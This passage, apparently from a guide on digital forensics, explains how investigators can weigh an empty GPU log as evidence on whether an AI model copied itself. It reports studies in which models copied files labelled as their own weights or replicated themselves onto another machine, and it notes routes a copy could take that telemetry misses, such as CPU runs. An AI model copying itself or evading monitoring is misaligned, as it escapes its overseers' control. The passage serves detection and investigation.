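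1. Ordinary copies keep 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.0009.
2. The traceless copy keeps its 0.01.
3. The possibility that no copy ran keeps its 0.9, if false alarms are rare enough to ignore.
4. The total is 0.9109, so the probability that any copy ran is 0.0109 ÷ 0.9109, or about 1.2%.

The searches have lowered the estimated probability of replication from 10% to 1.2%, while the probability of traceless replication has risen slightly, from 1% to 1.1%. No search result could contradict the traceless version, so no search can give it real support either. A credible case for it needs positive evidence, such as a message that only the original model could have written.

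### Files that could not have run

Some reports of an AI copying itself come from tests in which the copied files may not have been a working model. In 2024, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published tests by Meinke and colleagues in which models copied files presented to them as their own weights. An investigator should find out what was in the files before examining the GPU records of such a test.

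Since commercial models such as Claude and GPT can't access their own weights, a file labeled as their weights in a test must be a stand-in or another model. A stand-in can't produce tokens on any hardware. If the file is a stand-in, the GPU record would be empty whether or not the model tried to copy itself, so the empty record would have a likelihood ratio of 1 for the claim that it tried. The evidence for the attempt is the log of the model's commands.

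The claim that a working copy ran would be false, but the investigator would know this from the file, without GPU telemetry. The file's size is often sufficient evidence. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 35 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, so a file of a few kilobytes can't contain it. If the file is large enough to hold the model, the investigator can read its header or try to load it in an isolated environment.

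### Replicas that answered a greeting

Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, used models that could run. They tested 32 systems, each combining an open-weight model with the same agent harness. They told each system to replicate itself on another machine and gave it ten attempts. Eleven succeeded at least once, according to the main results, though the paper elsewhere gives the number as nine. Two of the best systems, built on Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, succeeded in 70% of their attempts.

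The machines were containers on one server with eight 80 GB NVIDIA A800 GPUs. The original system had seven GPUs and the target had one. The system had to log in to obtain the target container, transfer its harness and weights, install missing software, and start both a model server and an agent there. Systems with more than 30 billion parameters had two hours, and smaller ones had 40 minutes.

An attempt counted as a success if the model server and the agent were both running in the target container and the agent answered a tester's greeting. The criterion left out GPU readings, which were unnecessary because a running process and an answer are much more direct evidence of a working replica than high GPU memory use. An empty GPU log for a successful attempt would most likely mean that the log was faulty or that the model ran on the CPU. The target container had access to the server's full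 terabyte of main memory, which is more than enough to run any of these models without a GPU.

GPU telemetry could still have shown which model server produced the greeting. The greeting alone shows only that the agent works, because an agent in the target container could in principle have kept sending its requests to the original model. Pan and colleagues require a replica to be independent of the original, which is why they left out models available only through an API. A rise in memory use on the target's GPU, followed by activity at the moment of the greeting, would have confirmed that the new model answered. Shutting down the original before the greeting would have been an even simpler test.

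An empty GPU record would be strong evidence against an unconfirmed claim of replication on the same set-up. At 16 bits per weight, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct takes up about 66 gigabytes, most of the memory of the target's only GPU. The claim would cover that one GPU over two hours, so a record with a reading every 30 seconds would show a loaded model many times. The main remaining doubts would be that the model ran on a CPU or that the recorder failed.

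The rule on absent evidence also applies to the 21 systems that failed all ten attempts. A system with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten 35% of the time, while one with a true rate of 30% would do so only about 3% of the time. The results are therefore good evidence that these systems were not reliable at this task with this harness, but weak evidence that they could never do it.

### How to word the finding

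A report on an empty GPU record should state what the investigator searched, what a copy would have left there, and what remains possible. The Forensic Science Regulator distinguishes between "I found none of the material", which is a fact, and "None of the material was present", which may not be. Likewise, an investigator can report that the search found no unexplained GPU use, but can't conclude from the search alone that no copy ran.

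Forensic Focus' *It's not always what you find…*, an article on digital investigations, advises examiners to consider why they found nothing before they record that result. The search terms may have been wrong, the data may have been incomplete, or another examiner with other tools might have found part of a file. An investigator who reports a missing GPU record should at least give the log's sampling interval, its gaps, and the result of checking it against a job that certainly ran.

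European and British guidance differ on how to express the strength of evidence. ENFSI asks experts to give every probability as a number between 0 and 1, even if it rests on experience, and to indicate the likelihood ratio's order of magnitude in the report. The Forensic Science Regulator prefers a description in words if the expert relies only on experience that others can't inspect. For an empty GPU record, a numerical range seems best when the miss rate comes from test runs, and a description in words when every number is a guess.

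A finding about a single server might read as follows:

The examiner searched the GPU readings that the monitoring system collected from server A every 30 seconds between 1 and 14 September. The readings have no gaps longer than two minutes, and the examiner found no GPU memory use that the list of scheduled jobs does not explain. The scheduled job of 3 September appears in the readings, as do all 20 test runs of a model the same size as the 54-gigabyte model in question. If a copy of that model had run on one of this server's GPUs for an hour, the readings would very probably show it. They would not show a copy that ran on the server's CPU or on another machine, or whether anyone copied the weight files. The examiner considers this result about five to ten times as probable if no copy ran on server A as if one did. This estimate rests on the test runs and on the examiner's judgement that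 a CPU run was unlikely. It is not the probability that a copy ran, which also depends on the other evidence.

The probability of a copy after a search depends on the prior probability as well as on the search's result. If the result is ten times as probable without a copy as with one, the odds against a copy are ten to one only when the prior was 50%. That prior would fall to about 9%, and a prior of 10% would fall to about 1%.

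ENFSI also asks examiners to state that new information may change the assessment. If the company later discovers that server A had a second GPU that the monitoring system didn't cover, the examiner has to estimate the route shares and miss rates again.
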